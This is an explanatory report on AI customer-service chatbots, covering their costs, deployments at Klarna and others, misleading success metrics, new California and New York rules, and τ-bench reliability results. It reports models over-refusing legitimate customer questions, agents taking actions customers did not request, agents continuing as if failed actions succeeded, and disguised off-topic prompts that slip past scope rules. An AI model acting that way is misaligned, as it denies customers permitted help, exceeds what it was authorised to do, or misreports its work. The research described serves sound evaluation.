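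How much this costs is less clear. Nik Kale, a security specialist, told CIO.com that an ordinary question about an order takes 200 to 300 tokens and a request for a short program takes more than 2,000, roughly ten times as many. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said that if 5 to 8% of a bot's traffic were unrelated or complex, that traffic could account for a quarter or more of total spending. The two experts' estimates are consistent with each other, but the article names no company that measured its losses.

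Kale's comparison leaves out two things with opposite effects. A support bot reads the company's instructions and policies before each reply, however short the question, so simple questions are more expensive than they look. It also rereads the whole conversation each time, including nine earlier answers by the tenth message, so the cost of a long conversation grows faster than the number of messages.

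All prices and quantities in this example are assumptions. A shop pays $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes. The shop's instructions and policies take 2,000 tokens. An ordinary customer sends two 50-token messages and gets a 150-token reply to each. Someone who wants free programming help sends 100-token messages and gets 1,500-token replies.

| Conversation | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
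|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support, two messages | 4,300 | 300 | 1.7 cents |
| One request for code | 2,100 | 1,500 | 2.9 cents |
| Ten requests for code in one chat | 93,000 | 15,000 | 50.4 cents |

If the shop has 100,000 conversations a month and all are ordinary, it pays $1,740. If 5% of them are single requests for code, the bill rises only to about $1,800. If that 5% are ten-message sessions, it rises to about $4,170, and those sessions account for 60% of it. Suppliers' discounts for text that a model reads repeatedly would lower these figures. A program that opened 10,000 such sessions a day would cost the shop about $5,000 daily. Security specialists call a deliberate attempt to run up a bill a "denial of wallet" attack.

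Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group told CIO.com that anyone can use ChatGPT free of charge, and that a shop's bot is probably the worst tool for the job. Kale answered that free accounts have limits, while many support bots have none and run on more capable models. Nader Henein of Gartner thought that most large organisations had little to fear, because they either pay a flat rate or run their own models. On that view, the risk falls mainly on smaller companies that pay by use.

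Firmer evidence of loss comes from a related business. Vo (2026), in *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, describes losing tens of thousands of dollars in a year to people who exploited ChatPRD, her AI product for product managers. Some farmed its free trials, and one scheme ran it around the clock for free computing. ChatPRD is not a support bot, and people could resell access to it. Still, her losses show that some people will go to considerable trouble for free tokens, which St-Maurice doubted.

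A spending limit protects the company but can leave customers without a working chatbot. When Kaya and colleagues checked 200 websites with chatbot plug-ins in September 2024, they found 162 visible chatbots, of which 37 did not work. Thirteen of those failed because the owner's OpenAI quota had run out. The researchers did not establish who had used it up, and it may have been ordinary visitors. But one person with a long programming problem could also use up a small shop's quota, and the next customer would get an error message.

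### Why it is hard to keep a bot on the subject

Kaya and colleagues recovered the instructions that companies had given 219 website chatbots and found that 97% included a rule to turn away questions outside the bot's intended scope. But such a rule doesn't remove any of the model's abilities. A model that can explain a returns policy in plain English learned to do so from an enormous range of text, which is also how it learned to write Python and bolognese recipes.

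Specific instructions help more than vague ones. The same researchers tested eleven commercial models and found that visitors who could only type into the chat window sometimes got code from a bot with loose instructions, but got none when the bot was told not to perform tasks unrelated to its role. Their attempts were fairly simple, though, and a company can't list every unrelated task in advance.

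It can also be hard to decide which requests are unrelated, because that depends on the business. A parcel company's bot has little reason to provide recipes, but a supermarket's customer might well want one for the mince in their basket. Requests for Python scripts are off topic at a car dealer, though normal at a company that sells software to programmers. Horwitz gave "My brake light is on, what do I do?" as a typical question for a dealer's bot, and a filter that allowed only sales and bookings would reject it. Many real customers also explain their problem at length before asking their question, so their first few sentences may not seem to be about the company.

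In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how often each model accepted questions that fit its assigned job and refused ones that didn't. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for medical appointments, and gave each assistant 50 questions it should answer and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. They asked the exam questions first in their original form and then after another model had rewritten them to look relevant.

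Some models refused too many questions. A model from the French company Mistral refused 99.9% of the plainly unrelated questions but accepted only 73% of the proper ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 accepted 99.6% of proper questions but refused only 70% of the plainly unrelated ones and 4% of the disguised ones. The best models of the time did well on all three measures. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted 99.8% of proper questions and refused 95% of unrelated ones, disguised or not, and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed similarly.

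The researchers then added a reminder after each question for the model to go back to its instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, refusals of disguised questions rose from 37% to 94%, but the share of proper questions it accepted fell from 97% to 57%. With GPT-5, the share of proper questions accepted fell by less than one percentage point, but refusals of disguised questions rose only from 63% to 73%. A company that copies a stricter prompt from another company's bot therefore can't assume it will work the same way on its own model.

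Even a low rate of false refusals affects many customers, because most people who open a support chat want support. Of the shop's 100,000 conversations a month, 95,000 are from real customers and 5,000 are unrelated. If its bot refused real customers as often as the Mistral model refused the proper test questions, it would turn away about 25,500 of them a month. At the rate for Claude Opus 4.1, it would turn away about 180. The true figures would differ, because real customers don't write like test questions. Each customer turned away may phone the staff or shop elsewhere, and either costs the company far more than the three cents it saves by refusing to write a short program.

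Gogia expects the problem to intensify as models improve, because the boundary between intended and unintended use will blur. The results of Lei and colleagues support this only in part. Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 8% of plainly unrelated questions, and the larger and newer Opus 4.1 refused far more. In Alibaba's Qwen family, however, the versions that reason before they answer refused fewer unrelated questions on average than those that don't. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, and newer models may do better. But companies often choose a cheaper model for support, and the cheaper models performed poorly in these tests.

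Using a second model to screen questions before they reach the bot adds token costs and can delay replies. Kate Leggett of Forrester suggested replacing the general model with a small one built for a narrow subject, which she called the most expensive option. Kale preferred to monitor how many tokens each session uses and flag sessions that don't look like support. CIO.com notes that people can get around such limits by splitting a large task into small pieces, and that a customer with a complicated problem may reach the limit.

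A follow-up article, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), suggests that the best response may be to ignore the freeloaders and focus on serving customers well. The arithmetic supports that for the occasional recipe or short script. Long and automated sessions are different, but a company can limit them without deciding what counts as support. Ordinary code can count the messages in a chat and the tokens each visitor has used that day, and pass anyone who reaches the limit to staff. Customers with difficult returns then get help from a person, while anyone seeking free programming has to explain the request to staff.

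## Klarna and the record of large deployments

The Air Canada and Chevrolet cases became public because a customer lost money or somebody posted a joke. They can't show how often support bots get things right, since people rarely publicize conversations that go well. Companies whose bots handle millions of conversations are better able to measure that, and a few have published figures. Most of those figures measure how much work the bots took off staff, which is much easier to count than how many customers they helped.

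### What Klarna announced in 2024

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In February 2024 it announced the first month's results of a support assistant built with OpenAI. In the press release, reprinted as FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with staff, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers now resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million gain from the assistant and was now hiring few people other than engineers. Klarna was also reportedly considering a stock market listing, which gave it a reason to impress investors.

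Klarna counted all of this itself, and none of the figures measures the share of customers whose problem the assistant solved. The fall in repeat inquiries comes closest, because people whose problem remains often write again. But it leaves out customers who give up, phone, or complain to the shop that sold them the goods.

The drop from 11 minutes to 2 is hard to interpret without knowing which questions the assistant took. Suppose that before the launch, two-thirds of Klarna's chats were simple ones that staff finished in 4 minutes, and the other third took 25. The average would have been 11 minutes. If the assistant then took all the simple chats and finished them in 2 minutes, it would have halved the time for those customers, which is a good result but a much smaller improvement than the reported drop. Difficult chats would still have taken 25 minutes.

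The figure of 700 staff implies that each worker would handle about 3,300 chats a month, which leaves just under three minutes per chat in a 160-hour month. That fits with the earlier 11 minutes if staff handled several chats at once, if the 11 minutes included time spent waiting for replies, or if the assistant mostly got the quick questions. These explanations have different implications for how much difficult work the assistant can do.

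### Klarna starts hiring again

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer support again. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised the work, and that this had lowered quality. He wanted customers to know that they could always speak to a person. Klarna began with a pilot in which people worked remotely and chose their own hours.

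Klarna kept the assistant running while paying for more human support, a decision many commentators treated as proof that the assistant had failed. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, 22% more than in its first announcement, and had saved $60 million. Expanding both would make sense if the assistant handled routine questions well and the rest needed people, but also if it handled many questions badly but cheaply. The staffing and savings figures don't rule out the second possibility.

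Siemiatkowski's admission is better evidence than either number because it went against what he had been telling investors. But it is an executive's general remark about quality, without an error rate or a description of what went wrong. It doesn't establish whether the assistant gave wrong answers, gave correct answers that customers found unhelpful, or made it too hard to reach a person who could make an exception.

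### How a customer who gives up counts as a success

Companies mostly judge support bots by four measures. Containment is the share of conversations that end without reaching staff. Resolution is the share in which the customer's problem is solved, though companies differ in how they decide that. Satisfaction is usually a rating the customer gives at the end of the chat. Repeat contact is the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set time, such as a week.

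Containment, the share of inquiries handled without staff, is the easiest metric to measure and to misread. In *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant describes a customer who gets a response, closes the chat and never asks for a person. The company's dashboard records the chat as a success, although the customer may have given up. Anthropic's target of settling 70 to 80 percent of inquiries without staff has the same weakness if a company checks it only by counting handovers.

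An invented example shows how far the measures can differ from what customers experience. A shop's bot gets requests for help from 1,000 people, and 250 of them reach staff. The bot solves the problem for 500. Another 100 get a wrong answer and believe it, and 150 give up, of whom 60 contact the shop again within a week. Of the customers who never reached staff, 100 rate the chat. The 90 raters who got an answer, right or wrong, are pleased, and the 10 who gave up are not.

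| Measure | How the shop calculates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 750 of 1,000 never reached staff | 75% |
| Assumed resolution | 690 of 1,000 never reached staff and did not come back | 69% |
| Satisfaction | 90 of 100 ratings were good | 90% |
| Repeat contact | 60 of the 750 came back within a week | 8% |
| Problems the bot really solved | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |

The shop could improve its containment without helping anyone. If it hid the button for reaching staff and 100 of the 250 people who used to find it gave up, containment would rise to 85%.

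The 100 customers who believed a wrong answer also count as contained, and some of them give good ratings. Jake Moffatt might have done so on the day of his chat.

The definition of resolution also affects what companies pay. Intercom charges for each conversation that its support bot, Fin, resolves. It has counted a conversation as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after the bot's last answer without asking for more. Another supplier, Zendesk, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This spares companies from paying for a bot that often hands customers over to staff, but it also means that the supplier earns nothing from a prompt handover. A buyer should therefore ask how the supplier bills for conversations that customers abandon.

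Better measures cost more. A company can have staff read a random sample of the conversations the bot handled without a human agent, check whether promised refunds reached customers' cards, and ask customers a week later whether their problem was solved. It can also track each customer across chat, phone and email, so that someone who abandons the bot and calls the next morning counts as a repeat contact. The company could then report the share of problems solved, separately for simple and difficult questions, which Klarna's announcement did not do.

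### A bank that reversed and a marketplace that sold more

Commonwealth Bank of Australia based staffing decisions on a measure much like containment. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot on its phone line, and said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

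On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It conceded that the 45 roles were not redundant and that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors. Staff could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

The cuts are hard to justify even on the bank's own figure. Two thousand calls a week spread over 45 jobs is about nine calls a day for each person, far fewer than most call centre staff handle. The bot may have answered its callers well, but the bank misjudged how much work would be left, and a more accurate bot would not have corrected that estimate.

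Better evidence of benefit comes from an online marketplace. In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), Fang, Yuan and colleagues report randomised experiments on a large cross-border shopping platform in 2023 and 2024, with millions of users and products. The platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business, and the researchers compared customers or products that had it with others that didn't. The effects on sales ranged from nothing to a 16.3% increase, which came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. Sales rose because more visitors decided to buy, and inexperienced shoppers benefited most.

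This experiment is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison like Klarna's, because random assignment spreads easy questions across both groups. But it measures success by sales, which is the platform's criterion. A bot that told shoppers they had 60 days to return an item when they had 14 would also sell more, at least at first.

For support after the sale, most of the good results are reported by the companies involved. Anthropic announced in February 2025 that the taxi app Lyft had cut its average time to resolve a service request by 87% with an assistant built on Claude. That may well be a real improvement for people with simple requests, but like Klarna's figure, it doesn't measure how many requests were resolved correctly.

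### A model that advises staff

Companies can also use the model to assist the person who answers the customer. The best-known study of this arrangement is *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which first appeared in 2023 and came out in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. It covers 5,172 support staff at a large company that sells business software to small firms. Most of the data come from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

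The tool used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and records of the company's past chats. It monitored each conversation and suggested replies and links to technical documents. The suggestions went only to the staff member, who could send, edit or ignore them and remained responsible for the answer.

The company introduced the tool gradually, which let the researchers compare staff who had just received it with those still waiting. Staff with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled staff improved by about 30%. After two months in the job, staff using the tool did about as well as colleagues who had worked without it for more than six months. The most experienced staff became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. The researchers suggest that the tool passes on the habits of the best staff, who have less to learn from it.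 Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often.

A 15% rise in output would let a company handle the same number of chats with about 13% less staff time. That saving is modest compared with Klarna's claim that its assistant handled two-thirds of its chats, but a person reads each suggestion before the customer does and can catch an invented return period. Staff who handle several chats at once may still send a plausible suggestion without checking it, and new staff, who rely on the tool most, are the least likely to know that a rule is wrong. Quality fell slightly among the most experienced staff, which suggests that even they sometimes accepted a suggestion worse than what they would have written.

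The study is limited evidence for a shop today. The staff handled technical problems with business software, and the company chose who got the tool first, so the comparison is weaker than a full randomised trial. The model was also far less capable than current ones, which would probably give better suggestions. That might increase the gains or make staff less inclined to check them.

### What customers report

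Surveys include some customers whom dashboards miss, such as those who gave up. Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in 2025 for its *2026 Consumer Experience Trends* report. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general.

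The comparison is less damning than it sounds. People choose to ask ChatGPT for a recipe, and they can stop if it doesn't help. They usually contact customer service because something has already gone wrong, and often the company makes them talk to a bot first. A fairer comparison would be with people who took the same problems to staff, since staff fail customers too. Most of the customers surveyed got some benefit, although nearly one in five got none. The survey also can't separate language models from older scripted bots, because customers rarely know which kind they used.

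How often chatbots resolve a problem depends heavily on the type of request. Gartner, a research company, surveyed 497 customers about chatbots between December 2022 and February 2023. Among those who had used one, the share whose problem was resolved ranged from 58% for returns and cancellations to 17% for billing disputes. Nearly all of those chatbots were probably older and weaker than today's, so the percentages are out of date. The ranking is more likely to hold, because a return usually follows a written rule, while a billing dispute often requires someone to decide whom to believe and sometimes to admit that the company was wrong.

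In a public comment quoted by Brinsa, an anonymous New Yorker described yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave information the pharmacy had asked for. The commenter said they would rather sit in traffic for three hours in 95-degree heat, without air conditioning, than return another such call. This is one person's complaint, but a test of the system's answers would miss the problem, because the caller was trying to leave a message, not ask a question.

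### Rules on reaching a person

California has passed a law on this problem. In January 2026 Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced AB 1609, a bill that would have required large businesses to provide a live representative within five minutes of a request (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). A coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), called the requirements "vastly infeasible and onerous" and warned that companies would pass on the costs. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) accepted that people struggle to reach a person, but argued that the time limits were too rigid and the enforcement had gaps.

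The legislature softened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, as *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give a specific appointment within one business day. The customer must be able to ask in an ordinary way, such as typing the request or choosing it from a menu. After that, the company must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and all waits together under an hour.

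The law also bars these companies from presenting a chatbot as human, and requires them to disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would be misled. This rule addresses bots like BMW Toronto's "Quinn", which a customer mistook for a person.

Several provisions limit the law's effect. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable measures designed to comply, so one afternoon of long waits is not necessarily a violation. Requests by email, web form or voicemail have no 15-minute limit. Hospitals and credit reporting companies are exempt, as are telephone and water services that comply with certain state rules. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $10,000 is 0.002% of a year's revenue. The total could still become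 large if a court counted every ignored request as a separate violation, but the law's text leaves this unclear.

The law makes it harder to raise containment by ignoring people who ask for staff. It doesn't help customers who give up without asking, or who believe a wrong answer and so see no reason to ask. It also doesn't require the person who picks up to have the authority to grant a refund.

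New York City's proposal goes further in some respects. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that on 20 October 2026 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule for any company doing business there. The rule would apply where technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, it would cover phone menus as well as chatbots, and failing to disclose either at the start would be a deceptive trade practice.

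Accounts differ on how firmly the proposal would guarantee access to a person. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes a requirement to connect customers quickly to a person when a chatbot can't help them. In Brinsa's more qualified account, the city would presume that a company offering no way to reach a person was breaking the rule, but the company could try to prove otherwise. Customers would normally take a single step, such as pressing 0, to join a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the company could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback within a stated time. Such an alternative would have satisfied the pharmacy customer who only wanted to leave a message.

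Unlike California's law, the proposal also covers the quality of the answers. A company that promised customer service but kept sending people through irrelevant menus, or gave them irrelevant or wrong information, could be committing a deceptive practice. The city could therefore act against a company whose bot misstated a refund rule, without a customer like Moffatt having to prove a loss. The fines would be smaller than California's, at $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one.

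The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, said the rule's start date would depend on how many comments the department received, and that companies would then have a transition period. He hopes other cities and states will copy the rule.

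## τ-bench and how often models complete support tasks

Klarna never published the share of customers' problems that its assistant solved. It may not have known, because nobody records the right outcome of a live support conversation beforehand. Researchers avoid this problem by using a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks whose right outcomes they decide in advance. The best-known benchmark for customer service is τ-bench (tau stands for "tool, agent, user"). Sierra, a company that builds support agents for other businesses, released it in June 2024 and has since extended it to technical support, banking and phone calls.

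### From the customer's instructions to the grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can deal with a person over several messages and whether it follows a company's rules while doing so, both of which earlier benchmarks left out. Dana's broken headphones would make a typical task. The designers would fill a database with invented customers and orders, including hers, and give the agent the shop's policy and tools for reading and changing the records. They would also write private instructions for the customer, saying that Dana wants $80 back on her card, can't remember her order number and doesn't want a replacement.

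A second language model plays Dana. The agent can't see her instructions, so it has to ask what she wants. Between messages, the agent makes tool calls to look up or change records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the version the designers prepared, in which Dana has her refund and nothing else has changed. If the agent also had to tell her something, such as the total, the program checks that it did. There is no partial credit, so an agent that refunds the headphones but also cancels Dana's other order fails the task.

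The agent therefore gets no credit for a friendly reply announcing a refund unless the refund is in the database. The method also lets the agent take any route to the right result. But some mistakes leave no trace in the database. If policy requires the agent to get Dana's confirmation before changing an order and the agent skips that step, the final records look the same as if it had asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such a run can pass.

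### Counting repeated attempts

When Yao and colleagues first ran the test, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Newer models score much higher, but researchers still use a metric the paper introduced, pass^k, which is the probability that a model completes the same task correctly in all of k attempts, averaged over all the tasks.

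Suppose two models each complete 80% of tasks on a single attempt. The first always completes the same 80% and always fails the rest, so its pass^4 is also 80%. The second has an 80% chance of completing each task on any attempt, so its chance of completing a task four times in a row is 0.8^4, or about 41%, and eight times in a row about 17%. If four customers bring the second model the same problem, it will more often than not fail at least one of them.

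The first model is more useful to a shop because, once the shop has found the 20% of tasks that always fail, it can send those customers straight to staff. It can't do this with the second model, because every refund has the same 20% chance of failing.

Most real models fall between the two. To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes, c, and calculate the fraction of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. This fraction is C(c, k) divided by C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose a model passes a task in four of five runs. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the task counts as 60% towards pass^2. Only one of the five possible sets of four runs contains only successes, so the task counts as 20% towards pass^4.

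GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was under 25%. A model with a 61.2% chance of completing each task would have scored about 2%, so GPT-4o may well have been able to complete some tasks every time, but these made up less than a quarter of the total.

Developers also publish a measure called pass@k, which is easy to confuse with pass^k. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises as k grows, while pass^k falls. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep the one that works. It does not suit customer service, where a failed attempt can send a customer's refund to the wrong card.

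### Technical support, banking and phone calls

In the original tests the customer could only talk, but in technical support the customer often has to do something, such as restart a phone or turn off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a telecom test in which the simulated customer has an imitation phone and 30 tools for checking and changing its settings. The agent can change the customer's account but has to talk the customer through any step on the phone itself. A program creates the tasks by combining simple faults, and the agent passes a task only if the phone works at the end.

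GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks, but only 34% of telecom tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of the telecom tasks. The researchers also ran a version in which the agent operated the phone itself, to find out how much of the difficulty came from dealing with the customer. GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 percentage points, and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rose by 25. These models could often work out the repair but failed to get the customer to carry it out. They also tended to do worse with a nervous retired librarian than with an office administrator who used a phone every day.

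The next extension, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), made the rules harder to find. It contains 698 documents for a fictional bank, about 195,000 tokens in total, and 97 tasks that depend on them. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. Many of the tools appear only in the documents, so the agent has to find the right procedure before it can act. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. The scripted customer can also reveal new facts partway through a task. For example, a customer might mention that one of three lost cards was in a jacket pocket, but only after the agent has frozen all three.

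*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks, using simulated customers who spoke to them as if by phone. In text, GPT-5 completed 85% of these tasks. Voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51% when the customer had an American accent and a clear line, and 26 to 38% with varied accents, background noise and interruptions. Sierra's post announcing the voice and banking tests, *τ³-Bench*, describes identity checks as the main bottleneck. The agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, can't find the account, and fails everything that follows.

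Accents alone reduced the performance of xAI's model by 38% relative to ideal conditions, while Google's was almost unaffected. An average score could therefore look acceptable while customers with some accents got much worse service. Voice models also have less time to reason before answering. Text models that answer without reasoning first completed about 54% of the tasks, not far above the best voice model on a clear line.

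Newer voice models do well on at least one other test. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, reported a task success rate of 94.7% for the leading model in its voice test. That test is set up differently from τ-Voice, so the score doesn't measure how much voice models have improved since Ray and colleagues tested them.

### Scores since 2024

By 2026 the leading models routinely completed more than 80% of the retail, airline and telecom tasks on a single attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update on the banking test. Two years earlier, GPT-4o completed 35.2% of the airline tasks. Part of that rise comes from repairs to the test. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models, notes that the latest release includes more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks, so the old and new scores come from slightly different tests.

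The banking tasks were much harder. When Sierra released them in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% on a single attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. Finding the right documents was only part of the problem, because when Shi and colleagues gave each model exactly the documents it needed, the best result was still only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5.

In May, GPT-5.5 reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%, meaning it completed 20 of the 97 tasks in all four attempts. The best model in March completed nine. Sierra describes this as more than doubling, but the gain is about half when compared with another March setup, which completed 13 tasks in all four attempts despite a lower average. The models in the May update could also choose between several search methods and used their highest reasoning settings, so the gain may not be due entirely to the model itself.

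Sierra's researchers read thousands of these conversations to see what the stronger agents did differently. Weaker agents tended to search once at the start and work from whatever they found, while stronger ones searched again when the customer brought up something new. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, down from 19.4 for GPT-5.2, because its queries were more precise. Many models also took actions nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute after ordering the replacement card the customer wanted. An external check, the approach taken by PolicyGuard, could hold back actions the customer had not approved, whereas more knowledge of banking would not necessarily prevent them.

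Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an undated leaderboard, lists higher scores on the banking test, with 51.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. These results are probably more recent than Sierra's, because a smaller Qwen3.8 model came out in August 2026. But Artificial Analysis uses its own setup, so its 51.3% isn't directly comparable with Sierra's scores, which rose from 25.5% to 37.4%. The leading models now seem to complete about half of these tasks, which is still too few for a bank to leave them unsupervised.

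### Twenty attempts at each task

A larger test from Microsoft shows how much two models with similar averages can differ in reliability. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) wrote 507 tasks in retail, travel bookings, car insurance and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm, and ran each task 20 times with every model. As in τ-bench, a program checks the final records and fails any run with a wrong, missing or extra change.

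Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 47.5% on all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, completed 57.4% on a single attempt but only 17.6% on all 20, so the gap between the two models grows from 9 points to 30. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would complete a given task 20 times in a row about once in 3,500 tries. It did so on nearly half the tasks, which means its failures are largely concentrated on particular tasks. A company could therefore learn which jobs to give it.

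The smaller Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, completed 89% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 11% every time. It may have completed some tasks only by luck, but it probably had the ability to do most of them.

Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 completed 65.4% of tasks on a single attempt, GPT-5.6-sol 61.9% and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%. Scores also varied widely between industries. Opus 5 completed 81% of retail tasks but 50% of booking tasks, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of retail tasks but 8% of car insurance tasks. Retail was the easiest industry on average. Its policy is 945 words, compared with 3,684 for bookings, and its tasks need about half as many actions. An insurer therefore can't rely on a model's retail score when choosing an agent.

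Li and colleagues also sorted the failures by their main symptom. On average, 80% involved trouble with a tool. The agent got an error or a failed lookup and did not recover, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent made the wrong change. These failures are the worst kind for a company because the conversation ends normally and no error appears in the log. Wrong changes were the main symptom in 28% of o3-pro's failures and 2% of Opus 5's, or about 22% of all o3-pro's attempts and under 1% of Opus 5's. The true figures may be higher, since each failure has only one label and a run with tool trouble can also leave a wrong record.

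The simulated customers in this test cooperate and keep to one goal, so the failures are honest errors. (Another set of experiments, τ-break, concerns customers who push for refunds they are not owed.)

### The Princeton reliability study

A low pass^k can mean that a model is inconsistent or that it can't do the tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from ability. The Princeton University researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 general tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

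The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. The researchers ran each task five times and calculated p, the share of runs that succeeded. Then:

Outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of pass-or-fail results, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when a model succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task the model always passes or always fails scores 1, and one it passes half the time scores 0. Of the two imaginary models that average 80%, the one that always fails the same tasks would score 1 and the other would score 0.36. A model that failed every task would also score 1, because the metric is designed to ignore whether the repeated result is right.

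Running each task only five times makes models look more consistent than they are. The model with a true score of 0.36 would on average score about 0.49. An earlier preprint also contained a mistake in this calculation, so scores quoted from it may be wrong.

Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models, including the newest. The researchers had set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in choosing the next token, to zero wherever the supplier allowed it. Results still varied because small differences in how busy servers carry out the arithmetic can change a token, which then affects the tokens after it. A company therefore can't make its agent consistent by turning the randomness off. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach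 a task.

Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. That may be harmless when an agent looks up two purchases, but it matters when policy requires an eligibility check before a refund.

The researchers use "robustness" to mean how well an agent copes with faults and small changes. They made tools fail, renamed data fields and reworded requests without changing their meaning. Most models handled the technical faults well but did less well with rewording, so "end my plan" might get a different result from "cancel my subscription". Li and colleagues found that tool problems dominate failures. The two findings may be compatible, because trying again often solves a timeout, while a failed lookup may mean that the agent has the wrong name or order. Rabanser and colleagues excluded attacks from the study, so a high robustness score is not evidence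 that an agent can resist a customer who lies to it.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each model how confident it was after it finished a task. Recent models judged their confidence more accurately than earlier ones, and on τ-bench they were generally better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A company could use these ratings to send doubtful cases to staff.

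A language model measured safety by checking whole conversations for broken rules, including skipped identity checks, unauthorised changes and wrong amounts. This can catch mistakes that comparing databases misses, though the checking model can also make mistakes. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis' test of agents in simulated business software, includes such rules in its main score. It gives credit for the share of a task's objectives that the agent completes, but scores the task zero if the agent breaks a guardrail, a rule about what it must not do.

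Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. The result was somewhat better for customer service, since reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that support tasks may be easier to do consistently because they are more structured. The overall score excludes safety, which improved markedly in the newest models. The researchers kept safety separate because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

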